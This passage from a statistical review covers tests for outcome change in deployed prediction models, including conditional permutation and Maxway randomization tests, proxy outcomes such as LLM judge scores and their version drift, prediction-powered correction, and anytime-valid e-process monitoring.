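Suppose the algorithm pairs a first-period patient who has X = 0 with a second-period patient who has X = 1. Under the worked example's input drift, the odds that they swap labels are 0.2 × 0.2 to 0.8 × 0.8, or 1 to 16. Two patients with the same X swap labels half the time.

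The analyst first runs 50 rounds from the real labels to reach a starting list, then runs another 50 rounds from that list to produce each shuffle. The real labels and the shuffles are then all the same number of rounds from the starting list, which makes them exchangeable. Running fewer rounds keeps the test valid but lowers its power, because the shuffles stay too similar to the real labels.

Each label appears once on each side of the odds, so if the drift model's probabilities for one period are all too high by the same factor, that factor cancels. The CPT therefore requires a model of how the inputs differ between periods, but not of how common each period is overall. When outcomes arrive late, the analyst can skip correcting for the share of each period's outcomes that are known, because that correction cancels too.

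Other errors in the drift model don't cancel. For example, if its probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, the odds above become 1 to 9. With 200 records and the difference in illness rates as the statistic, the CPT gives false alarms about 16% of the time, the same as the CRT.

Berrett and colleagues compared the two tests in simulations with 50 records, 20 conditioning variables and 1,000 repetitions. Both tests used a linear model of how the tested variable depended on the others, but the true relationship was quadratic, cubic or S-shaped. Both gave more false alarms as the curvature increased, but the CPT's excess was substantially smaller in many cases. The CPT had slightly less power when the linear model was correct. It benefited from using the tested variable's real values, which carried a lot of information about the variable's distribution because the variable was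 continuous. A time label's real values reveal only the batch sizes, so the advantage is probably smaller in monitoring.

### When the team fixes batch sizes in advance

A team that takes exactly 100 records from each month has a further reason to prefer the CPT, which is exact for this design. To see why, suppose that H₀ is true, and that someone mixes up the records and removes their labels. The probability that a given assignment of labels is the real one is proportional to the product of p(Xᵢ | Rᵢ) × p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) over all records. The outcome factors are the same for every assignment, so they cancel. By Bayes' rule,

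p(Xᵢ | Rᵢ) = p(Rᵢ | Xᵢ) × p(Xᵢ) / p(Rᵢ)

The factors p(Xᵢ) also cancel, as do the factors p(Rᵢ), because every assignment uses each label the same number of times. This leaves the product of p(Rᵢ | Xᵢ), which is the CPT's weight. The real labels are therefore one more draw from the same distribution as the shuffled labels, for any number of periods and any batch sizes.

Independent redraws don't match this design, and the mismatch can seriously hurt the test's performance. Suppose a team takes 100 records from each of two periods, the inputs don't drift, and the illness rate rises from 18% to 36%. The statistic is the absolute difference between the number of ill patients in the second period and the number the drift model predicts. About 54 patients fall ill, 36 of them in the second period, where the drift model predicts 27, so the statistic averages 9.

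- In a CRT, each of the 54 ill patients lands in either period by a coin toss. The redrawn difference has a standard deviation of 3.7, and the test detects the change 72% of the time.
- If the analyst counts patients who stay well, the real difference is the same size, but now 146 patients are assigned by coin toss. The standard deviation is 6.0 and the power drops to 18%.
- The CPT gives the same p-value for both counts and has a power of 82%.

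The redrawn counts vary too much because the redrawn batches vary in size, while the real batches do not. Lee and colleagues analysed a statistic of this kind and warned that a test designed for random batch sizes may not control false alarms when the sizes are fixed. In this example the mismatch only reduces the test's power.

Lee and colleagues solve the problem by making the batch sizes random. With 500 records from each of two periods and the settings from their simulations, the algorithm keeps 926 of the 1,000. It tosses a fair coin 926 times to decide how many of these come from the first period, and takes the rest from the second. If either period has too few records, which happens about 1.4% of the time here, the algorithm accepts H₀. Otherwise, the 926 records look like independent draws, each from a randomly chosen period, so any conditional independence test can use them.

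Lee and colleagues prove that this preserves a test's validity in large samples. With a CRT and a correct drift model, the test is valid at any sample size, because accepting H₀ when records run out can only prevent false alarms. The drawback is that it discards 7% of the records here, and 15% with 100 records per period. Lee and colleagues leave the case of more than two groups to future work.

### Holding more than the batch sizes fixed

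Fixing the batch sizes removes the intercepts from a logistic drift model, and fixing more quantities can remove the other parameters. With two periods, the probability of a list of period labels depends on the unknown coefficients only through the number of second-period records and the total of each input over those records. These quantities are called *sufficient statistics*. Lists that share the same values of them are equally likely whatever the coefficients are, so an analyst who draws only from those lists doesn't need to estimate the coefficients.

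In the worked example, the totals determine how many patients with each value of X belong to each period, so the method amounts to shuffling labels separately among patients with X = 0 and patients with X = 1. Li and Liu describe a 2020 method by Huang and Janson that applies the same idea to knockoffs, a related technique for selecting variables.

The logistic form still has to be right, and the inputs have to be coarse. If one input is a laboratory value recorded to several decimal places, hardly any other list of labels will have exactly the same total. Nearly every redraw then reproduces the real labels, and the test can't detect anything. Rounding the values would restore some power, but drift within bins would again be a problem.

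### Statistics built from residuals

The analyst can also keep the ordinary redraws and choose a statistic that is less sensitive to the drift model. With two periods numbered 0 and 1, let m(X) be the outcome model's prediction and p(X) the drift model's probability of the second period. The statistic

S = Σᵢ (Yᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) × (Rᵢ − p(Xᵢ))

is the one suggested earlier for the distilled CRT, here without the absolute value. The redrawn values centre on 0. If H₀ is true, the real value has an expected value of

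Σᵢ (m*(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ)) × (p*(Xᵢ) − p(Xᵢ))

where m* and p* are the true functions. Each term is the outcome model's error times the drift model's error, so the sum is 0 if either model is correct. Statisticians call this property *double robustness*. According to Li and Liu, Niu and colleagues proved in 2022 that the ordinary CRT with this statistic is doubly robust under weak assumptions.

The worked example's input drift shows the effect. The true risks of illness are 0.10 and 0.50, and the true probabilities of the second period are 0.2 and 0.8. The table gives false alarm rates for one-sided tests at the 5% level, using a normal approximation:

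| Outcome model's risks (X = 0, X = 1) | Correct drift model | Drift model of 0.25 and 0.75, 200 records | Drift model of 0.25 and 0.75, 2,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.50 (correct) | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.15, 0.45 | 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 0.30, 0.30 (ignores X) | 5% | 16% | 74% |

A doubly robust test tolerates an arbitrarily bad outcome model only if the drift model is good. If the drift model is poor, the false alarm rate depends on how well the analyst has modelled the outcome, which is the dependence the CRT was meant to remove.

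Using two imperfect models is still better than relying on one. The bias in S grows in proportion to the number of records n, while its random variation grows with √n, so the bias becomes negligible if the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than 1/√n. With 10,000 records, 1/√n is 0.01. Two errors of 0.03 have a product of about 0.001, which is well below that, while an error of 0.03 in the drift model alone would be well above it.

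The product formula applies only to the centre of S, but the spread can also be wrong when overlap is weak. In an earlier example, a drift model that put the chance of the second period at 2% instead of 5% raised the false alarm rate to 21%, even with a perfect outcome model. Dividing S by its estimated standard deviation, separately for the real data and each redraw, fixes this in large samples. The result is the generalised covariance measure of Shah and Peters, which analysts usually compare with a normal distribution instead of redrawing labels. Lee and colleagues show that when the averages are known, this measure also works with fixed batch sizes, without discarding records.

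S still detects only changes in the average outcome, so it misses changes that cancel out across cases, like the one in the worked example. MEND's statistic can detect that change, but it is not a sum of products of residuals, so the formula does not protect it against a poor model of input drift.

### Recalibrating the redraws with an outcome model

The Maxway CRT of Li and Liu builds a similar protection into the redraws, so it works with many more statistics. Maxway stands for "model and adjust X with the assistance of Y", where X is the tested variable, here the time label.

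Li and Liu motivate the method with an example that has three relevant variables. In monitoring terms, suppose a hospital records hundreds of inputs, but the probability that a patient comes from a given period depends only on referral source and age, and the risk of illness depends only on age and blood pressure. An analyst chooses a few inputs, redraws the period labels from their distribution given those inputs, and uses only those inputs in the statistic.

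The test is valid if the chosen inputs include referral source and age, because the redraws then account for all of the input drift. It is also valid if they include age and blood pressure, because once these are known, the other inputs provide no further information about the outcome. Under H₀, neither does the period, even though the redraws don't account for the drift in referral sources. Knowing something about the outcome therefore gives an analyst a second way to get a valid test.

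The general method replaces the chosen inputs with two summaries:

1. Fit a drift model to unlabelled records and summarize its prediction as h(X).
2. Fit an outcome model and summarize its prediction as g(X), if necessary adding the few inputs that matter most to it.
3. Use the unlabelled records to fit a small regression of the time label on g(X) and h(X).
4. Redraw the labels from this regression, and compute a statistic that depends on the inputs only through g(X) and h(X).

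Suppose that in the worked example, a heavy penalty removes X from the drift model, so the model gives every patient a 50% chance of coming from each period. An ordinary CRT then amounts to the unrestricted permutation test, which gave false alarms 98% of the time. In the Maxway CRT, the outcome model separates patients with a risk of 0.1 from those with a risk of 0.5. The small regression estimates that 20% of the first group and 80% of the second come from the second period, so the redraws are correct again.

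The predicted risks don't have to be accurate for this to work. An outcome model that predicted 0.3 and 0.4 would separate the two groups equally well. But if the outcome model ignored X too, the small regression couldn't distinguish the groups, and the false alarm rate would return to 98%.

Li and Liu prove that

false alarm rate ≤ α + 2 × Δ_R × Δ_Y + Δ_small

All three errors are total variation distances over the whole list of records. Δ_R measures how much the inputs still reveal about the time labels once the two summaries are known, and Δ_Y measures how much they still reveal about the outcomes. Δ_small is the error in the small regression. If Δ_R and Δ_Y are both 0.2, the product term adds 0.08, compared with roughly 0.2 for an ordinary CRT. The method is only "almost" doubly robust because neither large model can remove Δ_small. This error is usually small, since a regression on a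 few summaries is much easier to fit than one on hundreds of inputs.

Like the earlier bound, this one is uninformative for large tests, where both distances approach 1. Li and Liu derive sharper results for simple statistics, including the sum of residual products, but assume that the tested variable is normally distributed, which a time label is not. In one of their examples, with sparse linear models fitted by the lasso, the product term equals the CRT's bound multiplied by √(s × log(d)/n), ignoring constants, where s is the number of inputs that affect the outcome, d is the total number of inputs, and n is the number of records with outcomes. With s = 5, d = 500 and n = 250, this factor is about 0.35.

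Their simulations used 250 records with outcomes, 500 inputs and between 250 and 2,000 unlabelled records, with 500 repetitions for each setting. Five inputs affected both the tested variable and the outcome. The Maxway CRT produced far fewer excess false alarms than either the CRT or the CPT when these shared inputs dominated or unlabelled records were scarce. This held whether the tested variable was normally distributed or yes-or-no, and the yes-or-no case corresponds to monitoring with two periods. The lasso had shrunk the coefficients of the shared inputs, so the CRT and CPT adjusted for only part of their effect.

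This incomplete adjustment also distorted power. The CRT and CPT were better than the Maxway CRT at detecting effects in the same direction as the leftover bias, and worse at detecting effects in the opposite direction. If a hospital's patients are getting sicker and the drift model understates that change, a real rise in risk would be easier to detect and a real improvement in care would be harder. Averaged over both directions, the methods had similar power.

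The theoretical guarantee requires the analyst to fit the outcome model on separate records. Li and Liu also tried fitting it on the tested records, which saves data but loses the guarantee. Reusing the records controlled false alarms better with linear models and the lasso, but worse with random forests. A team with a flexible outcome model should therefore set some records aside. The team also has to accept a restricted statistic, which will miss any change that doesn't show up in g(X) or h(X).

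### Allowing for a stated error

Javanmard and Mehrabi's Pearson chi-squared test ranks each real value among its artificial copies, divides the possible ranks into L equal groups, and checks whether each group contains about 1/L of the records. In the robust version, the analyst sets an upper limit δ on the average total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions for a single record. The test then lets each group's expected share differ from 1/L by up to δ, uses the shares that best fit the data, and divides the statistic by 1 + Lδ. This version doesn't require an outcome model.

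In the earlier simulation, where the assumed standard deviation was 4% too large, δ is 0.027. With 5,000 records in four groups, each group is expected to contain 1,250, and the robust test treats any counts between about 1,113 and 1,387 as a perfect fit. The unadjusted test had given far too many false alarms at the 10% level. The robust test gave none in 1,000 runs.

This robustness reduced the test's power. In the same setting, the outcome also depended strongly on the tested variable, moving by four standard deviations of noise per unit. The robust test detected this dependence in 88% of runs with the large-sample threshold and 63% with the stricter threshold that is valid for any sample size. With a correct model and no allowance, both figures were 100%. More records don't fully solve the problem, because a change that moves every group's share by less than δ still counts as a perfect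 fit.

The analyst also has to choose δ, which applies to one record at a time and so doesn't grow with the size of the test. But the analyst can't establish a reliable limit from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the form of the drift. When the time label has only two periods, many of the artificial copies tie with the real label, and breaking these ties at random probably lowers the power further.

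### Weighting records instead of redrawing labels

Another family of tests uses the same knowledge of input drift as a set of weights. Each second-period record gets the weight

w(X) = p(X | first period) / p(X | second period)

With equal batch sizes, an input's weight is the drift model's probability that it came from the first period divided by the probability that it came from the second. In the worked example, the weights are 4 for patients with X = 0 and 0.25 for patients with X = 1. The weighted illness rate in the second period is 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.18, the same as the first period's rate. If H₀ is true, weighting makes the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes the same in both periods.

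Lee and colleagues discuss several such tests, including a weighted comparison of ranks that Hu and Lei introduced in 2024. That test requires a second ratio, for the outcomes given the inputs. Chen and Lei modified it in 2025 to reduce the bias from estimating the ratios. Lee and colleagues' own tests require only the ratio for the inputs. One trains a classifier to tell the two periods apart after weighting, and another uses a kernel to measure the distance between them.

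An error in the drift model does similar damage here. With probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the weights are 3 and 0.33, and the weighted illness rate, after rescaling the weights, is 0.22 instead of 0.18. Weighting also adds noise, because a few records can dominate the average. In the worked example, 100 weighted records are about as informative as 31 unweighted ones. In the earlier case of 200 inputs that each shift by 0.2 standard deviations, matching a single unweighted record would take about 3,000 weighted ones. With the same drift, a residual-based CRT needs only about four times as many records.

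Lee and colleagues compared these methods in 500 simulations per setting. There were 10 inputs and the average outcome shifted by 0.5 under the alternative. In the strong-drift setting, four inputs shifted by one standard deviation, so the weights had no upper limit. In the limited-drift setting, the inputs stayed within a narrow range, which kept the weights bounded. The generalised covariance measure used random forests and the random batch sizes described above. The results at the 5% level with 2,000 records were:

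| Method | Strong drift: false alarms | Strong drift: power | Limited drift: false alarms | Limited drift: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted ranks (Hu and Lei) | 3.0% | 68.8% | 6.2% | 99.6% |
| Weighted ranks with less bias (Chen and Lei) | 6.0% | 67.4% | 4.4% | 99.4% |
| Weighted classifier (Lee and colleagues) | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4% | 99.0% |
| Weighted kernel distance (Lee and colleagues) | 7.0% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 100% |
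| Generalised covariance measure | 4.4% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 93.0% |

With only 200 records, the weighted classifier gave false alarms 21.6% of the time under limited drift, compared with 4.6% for the generalised covariance measure. When the outcomes were very variable, however, the generalised covariance measure lost power, and the tests that need only the input ratio did better than the two rank tests.

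In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues drew samples from data on 21,263 superconductors, with 81 inputs. They created input drift that depended on the square of one input and drew the outcomes independently of the inputs, so H₀ was true. When they estimated the weights with a linear logistic regression, several of the weighted tests, especially those based on classifiers, gave too many false alarms. A more flexible kernel regression reduced the problem considerably.

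The outcomes in that experiment were unrelated to the inputs, so input drift could not have changed the outcomes. The classifiers were probably detecting input drift that the weights had failed to remove. A test that compares whole joint distributions is sensitive to this remaining drift even if the drift is unrelated to the outcome. A residual-based statistic would have been much less affected, because an outcome model that predicts the same average for everyone would have been correct.

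### Applying the remedies to change points

Berrett and colleagues, Li and Liu, Javanmard and Mehrabi, and Lee and colleagues did not try their methods on change points. In the closest experiment, Berrett and colleagues tested whether the duration of Washington bicycle rides in October 2011 depended on the date. They got p-values of 0.115 with the CPT and 0.129 with the CRT. Javanmard and Mehrabi asked the same question with a variant of their test that ranks groups of four rides instead of single rides, and got p-values of 0.046 with the large-sample threshold and 0.39 with the stricter one. These tests redrew the outcomes (the ride durations) instead of the dates, and none estimated when a change occurred.

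The CPT would be the easiest remedy to add to MEND. The analyst would replace the redrawn labels with weighted shuffles and leave the rest of the algorithm, including the search over candidate dates, unchanged. This would make the test exact for the fixed batch sizes that Huang and colleagues assume, as long as the drift model is correct up to a factor for each period.

The Maxway CRT suits MEND-LAD better than it suits MEND, because the basic version of MEND-LAD already reduces the inputs to two predictions, m₀(X) and m₁(X). These could serve as g(X), and the small regression would then predict which of the T periods a record comes from. To keep Li and Liu's guarantee, the analyst would have to fit the mixture on separate records.

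The analyst could run a doubly robust search by computing the sum of residual products for every candidate date τ, replacing R with an indicator of whether the record comes after τ. The analyst would then divide each sum by its estimated standard deviation, take the largest absolute value as the test statistic, and recompute that statistic on every redraw. The weighted tests are harder to adapt because each candidate date needs its own weights and the threshold for the largest of several overlapping statistics would require a new calculation.

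## Can proxy outcomes stand in for slow or costly ones?

The tests described so far need true outcomes, which may take months to arrive or require an expert to read each case. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites work that calls the scarcity of true outcomes the central open challenge in monitoring health AI. Teams therefore often use a *proxy outcome*, a cheaper or faster measurement in place of Y. A hospital might count billing codes for heart failure instead of paying doctors to review charts, or check whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see how long patients survive. A software company might replace human reviewers with a *judge model*, a language model that grades other models' answers.

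### What a test on a proxy tests

Let Z be the proxy. If the analyst replaces Y with Z and changes nothing else, the CRT tests the null hypothesis

p(Z | X, R) = p(Z | X) for every period R

The proof of validity works for any variable in place of Y, so the test is valid for this hypothesis if the drift model is correct. But the team wants to know about Y. The proxy's distribution is an average over the possible true outcomes:

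p(Z | X, R) = Σ_y p(Z | Y = y, X, R) × p(Y = y | X, R)

If there is no outcome change, the second factor does not depend on R. The proxy's null hypothesis is then true as long as the first factor does not depend on R either:

p(Z | Y, X, R) = p(Z | Y, X)

The *stable-measurement condition* requires the proxy to have the same distribution in every period among cases with the same inputs and the same true outcome. The proxy can be inaccurate, and more so for some inputs than others, as long as its errors stay the same over time. A rejection is then evidence that the relationship between inputs and the true outcome has changed, with a false alarm rate of at most α. If the condition fails, a rejection means only that this relationship or the measurement of the outcome has changed.

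### A judge that changes when the outcome does not

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers 10% of questions wrongly in each of two periods, and the mix of questions stays the same. In the first period, a judge model flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, or 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 12.5% of all answers. Before the second period, the judge's provider updates it, and its false positive rate (the share of right answers it flags) rises to 10%, so it flags 17% of all answers. A two-sided CRT at the 5% level that compares the flag rates raises an alarm about 81% of the time with 1,000 answers from each period, and 98% of the time with 2,000.

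| | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | All answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 10% | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| Second period, judge changes | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Second period, assistant gets worse | 16% | 80% | 5% | 17% |
| Second period, both change | 13% | 80% | 2.4% | 12.5% |

The flag rate also reaches 17% if the judge stays the same and the share of wrong answers rises to 16%, so no test that uses only the flags can distinguish these two cases. In the last row, a more lenient judge completely hides a real decline.

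Even a stable judge reduces the test's power. When the share of wrong answers rises by 6 percentage points, the flag rate rises by only 4.5 points, and the test needs about twice as many answers as it would with true outcomes. Using the judge is often still worthwhile, since a flag can cost far less than a human review.

If the company has stored the old answers, it can score both periods with the new judge. In the second row, the flag rate would then be 17% in both periods, and the false alarm rate would return to 5%. Adding the judge's version to the inputs would work less well, because it would reveal the period and hide any outcome change that happened at the same time.

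Measurement can shift even when the same judge is used throughout. If the assistant starts to write longer answers and the judge gives longer answers higher scores, equally good answers will get different scores in the two periods. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, padded answers with harmless filler and found a resulting bias of 0.55 for their smallest judge and still about 0.13 for much stronger ones.

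### How stable are judge models?

A single version of a judge can be quite consistent. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, ran GPT-4o Mini ten times on 200 cases per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide.

New versions of a judge model are much less predictable. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes in the study shifted the average score by between 19 and 133 points, some up and some down. The largest shift, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, would have looked like a 133-point decline in the students' writing. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed this false decline on average, leaving a typical error of about 7 points.

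The average score may also miss the most important change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared successive versions of three open-weight judges on machine learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma seemed to become stricter, but the evidence was weak outside a small set of specially constructed proposals. The new version of Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different justification for each. Recalibration can correct a shift in the average but can't recover differences between proposals that have the same score.

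Yang and colleagues found less change between successive releases of MiniMax models. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on the datasets of paired answers, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is some evidence that updates can be harmless, but a judge's measurements can shift even when its accuracy stays the same, because it can make more errors of one kind and fewer of another.

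*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can retire or update models without notice, and recommends continual revalidation. A team can do this by having the current judge regularly rescore *anchors*, a fixed set of cases with human labels. Since the cases and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can systematically change the gap between its scores and the labels. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100.

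*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used anchors to determine whether the judge or the monitored system had changed. In the main configuration, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors for every five new items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method detected a judge change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in every run on the second.

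However, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes to the system when it used only 50 anchors and rescored one for every 20 items. The judge's scores triggered the main alarm before the anchors provided enough evidence. Li introduced all the judge changes deliberately, so the experiments do not show how often such changes happen in practice. Anchors also can't show how a judge scores kinds of answers that the set does not include.

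### Proxies that cannot reveal an outcome change

A proxy Z also fails if it is a fixed function of X, as the deployed model's own predicted risk is. In that case, p(Z | X, R) is the same in every period, whatever happens to Y. The proxy's null hypothesis is then always true, so the CRT detects an outcome change no more often than it gives false alarms.

Some monitors that need no outcomes have the same limitation. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, which monitors how much predictive models disagree. This can give useful warning when inputs drift towards cases the models handle poorly. But if the models are fixed, their disagreement on a case depends only on its inputs, so it can't show that the outcome for such cases has changed.

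A proxy that measures something beyond X can also miss a change in the outcome. If a company changes its refund policy but the judge model still grades by the old one, the assistant's old answers become wrong while their scores stay the same. Early clinical signs can also miss a change that comes later. If hospitals get better at treating heart attacks, fewer patients with a given blood pressure will die, but blood pressure may not change.

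### Using a proxy only to learn about the inputs

A safer approach is to use true outcomes in the test and proxies only to learn how the outcome depends on the inputs. Li and Liu's surrogate-assisted Maxway CRT does this. The ordinary Maxway CRT recalibrates its redraws with a summary g(X) from a model fitted to true outcomes. The surrogate-assisted version gets g(X) from a model that predicts the proxy from the inputs, fitted to a large set of records without true outcomes.

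The proxy doesn't have to be on the same scale as the outcome. In the worked example, suppose patients who stay well average one billing code for the illness and patients who fall ill average four. Patients with X = 0, whose risk is 0.1, then average 1.3 codes, while those with X = 1, whose risk is 0.5, average 2.5. A regression of the code count on X separates the two groups without using any true outcomes.

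This works because the code count depends on X only through the illness. Li and Liu prove that for yes-or-no outcomes, any proxy with this property can identify a suitable g(X), as long as its distribution differs between ill and well patients. An early sign also works if the inputs affect the outcome only through that sign. When neither condition holds, g(X) may be poor, but this can't by itself cause false alarms if the drift model is right, because the redraws are then correct for any g(X). Changes in billing practices over time also affect only g(X), since the test uses true outcomes.

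Li and Liu simulated perfect proxies and one that also depended on ten irrelevant inputs. The tests using these proxies all gave fewer false alarms than the CRT and the CPT. With 2,000 unlabelled records and a perfect proxy, the false alarm rate was about 5%, compared with more than 7.5% for the CRT and the CPT in a linear setting and more than 10% in a nonlinear one. A strong but imperfect proxy did better than a weak but perfect one when there were few unlabelled records, and worse when there were many.

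Li and Liu also applied the method to health records from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston. Some earlier studies had found that among people with type 2 diabetes, those who are overweight have a lower risk of heart failure, a pattern known as the obesity paradox. They tested whether being overweight was related to heart failure after accounting for 516 other features. They had records for 11,858 patients, but doctors had reviewed the charts of only 84, of whom 27 had heart failure. The proxy was the logarithm of the number of diagnostic codes for heart failure. A patient with heart failure had a higher value than one without it about 85% of the time.

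The p-values were 0.041 for the Maxway CRT, 0.052 for the CRT and 0.116 for the CPT. The estimated relationship was positive, so the data did not support the paradox. Li and Liu write that both the Maxway CRT and the CRT reject at the 5% level, but the CRT's p-value is just above 0.05. With 1,000 redraws, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007, so the difference between 0.041 and 0.052 could be due to chance in the redraws. The study shows that the Maxway CRT can run with very few true outcomes, but not that it was more accurate than the CRT.

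### Carrying a test to a population without outcomes

Proxies can also help when one population (the source) has true outcomes and another (the target) has none. In *Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2024) present csPCR, which tests whether a treatment is related to an outcome in the target, given other facts about each patient. It also uses proxies measured after treatment, such as length of hospital stay. The treatments, patients and proxies can differ between the populations, but the distribution of the outcome given all of them must be the same.

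The test extends the Pearson chi-squared test of Javanmard and Mehrabi, which checks whether the records are spread evenly over groups of ranks. Instead of counting every source record once, csPCR gives it the weight

w = p(treatment, patient facts, proxies | target) / p(treatment, patient facts, proxies | source)

If the null hypothesis is true in the target, the total weight in each group should be about the same. Xu and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate approaches the stated level as the number of records grows, provided that the distributions used to compute the weights are known and the weights don't vary too much.

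Large weights make the totals noisy, so a second version of csPCR subtracts the part of the noise that the proxies and other variables can predict. In one simulation with 500 source outcomes, an older resampling method had a power of 33%, the first version of csPCR had 44%, and the second had 80%. The second version's advantage over the first disappeared when the model of the proxy had the wrong form.

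A group of hospitals could use csPCR, with the period in place of the treatment, to check for outcome change at a hospital whose outcomes have not arrived yet. They would need outcomes from the same periods at another hospital, and the distribution of outcomes given the period, inputs and proxies would have to be the same at both hospitals. But csPCR can't use outcomes from old records to test for outcome change in new ones, because it would have to assume that this distribution had stayed the same.

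Xu and colleagues make such an assumption in their study of COVID-19 medication at Duke University's hospitals. The source was 1,131 patients admitted before 30 November 2021, and the target was 792 admitted later. The p-values for a relationship between medication and death within 90 days were 0.025 and 0.032 for the two versions of csPCR, compared with 0.663 for the older method. The death rate fell from 14.3% in the source to 3.7% in the target. They suggest that vaccines, better treatments and new virus variants may have contributed, but their data did not include vaccination status or the variant. The distribution of deaths given the recorded data may therefore have changed, which makes the p-values hard to interpret.

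### Correcting many proxies with a few true outcomes

Treating predicted outcomes as real ones raises the false alarm rate, as *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small number of true outcomes to correct a large number of proxies. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate of an average outcome as

λ × (average of Z over unlabelled records) + (average of Y − λZ over labelled records)

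where λ controls how much the estimate relies on the proxies. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the proxy is biased, as long as the labelled records are a random sample of the same cases.

In the AI assistant example, the judge flags 12.5% of answers in the first period and 17% in the second. With λ = 1, corrections from human reviews of a random sample would average −2.5 and −7 percentage points, so both estimates centre on the true 10%. The team needs new reviews in each period because the old correction would be wrong for the new judge.

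The choice of λ affects precision. In the second period, setting λ = 1 would give a higher variance than ignoring the judge. The best value is about 0.45, and with plenty of unlabelled answers it gives the same precision as collecting 45% more human reviews. In the first period, when the judge was more accurate, the best λ is about 0.62 and the gain is equivalent to 86% more reviews.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use this method to monitor a deployed model's average loss, such as its error rate. Their monitor raises an alarm on strong evidence that the loss, averaged over time, exceeds its original level by more than a set tolerance. It controls false alarms no matter how poor the proxies are, as long as some true outcomes arrive in every round.

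In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after round 200. Each round had one true label and 15 labels predicted by another model. The average loss passed the tolerated level at round 280. A monitor that used both kinds of label raised an alarm at about round 500, compared with round 530 for one that used only the true labels. More accurate labelling models led to earlier alarms, at about round 450 with GPT-4.1. Performance had declined, so the alarms were correct, but the decline came from a change in the questions, and input drift alone can raise the average loss.

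The same correction could be used to test for outcome change. With two periods numbered 0 and 1, and p(X) as the drift model's probability of the second, the analyst could compute

S = λ × (average of Z × (R − p(X)) over unlabelled records) + (average of (Y − λZ) × (R − p(X)) over labelled records)

If there is no outcome change and the drift model is correct, the expected value of S is 0, even if the judge changes. In the example, with λ = 1 and equal numbers of answers from the two periods, the judge's update adds 0.011 to the first average and subtracts 0.011 from the second. The labelled records must be a random sample of all the records, or the analyst must reweight them to match.

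Redrawing the time labels would not give an exact p-value for S, because it would remove the real link between the judge's scores and the period. The analyst would instead divide S by its estimated standard deviation and compare the result with a normal distribution, an approximation that is accurate only in large samples. S would also miss outcome changes that cancel out across cases.

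## Can the test run continuously without piling up false alarms?

If a team tests a deployed model every month on new data, and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% in a year and 84% in three years. If the team instead reruns the test each month on all the records so far, the tests share data, so the chance rises more slowly, to about 20% after twelve tests, but it keeps rising for as long as the team keeps testing.

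The simplest remedy is to divide the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the planned tests. With twelve monthly tests, each runs at a level of 5%/12 = 0.42%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5%. If a test had 80% power at the 5% level, the stricter level reduces its power to about 44%. It also raises the minimum number of redraws per test from 19 to 239.

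If the monitoring has no end date, the significance levels have to shrink over time so that their sum stays below 5%. Halving the level every month, starting from 2.5%, would leave 0.0012% for the twelfth test, which would need more than 80,000 redraws to produce a p-value that small. More refined schedules lower the level more slowly and adjust it based on earlier p-values, but the team still has to divide a fixed total among an unknown number of tests.

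### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

Another kind of test stays valid however often the team checks it. It works like a bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against H₀ as records arrive. Before seeing each record, the bettor sets a rule that turns the record into a nonnegative factor, which then multiplies the wealth. If H₀ is true, the factor's expected value given everything seen before that record must be at most 1. The wealth is then an *e-process*, meaning that under H₀ its expected value is at most 1 whenever the bettor stops, even if they decide when to stop by watching the wealth.

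Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a test:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, suppose the bettor stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and let q be the probability that it ever reaches 20. The expected final wealth is at least 20q but at most 1, so q is at most 1/20. The team can check the wealth after every record and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

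### The model-X version

Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X*, build such a bet from the ingredients of a CRT. The analyst chooses a score h, which can be any positive function of a record's label, outcome and inputs. The record then multiplies the wealth by

h(R, Y, X) / average of h(R′, Y, X) over labels R′ drawn from p(R | X)

If H₀ is true, the real label is a draw from p(R | X), even when the outcome is known. The numerator's expected value therefore equals the denominator, so the factor averages exactly 1.

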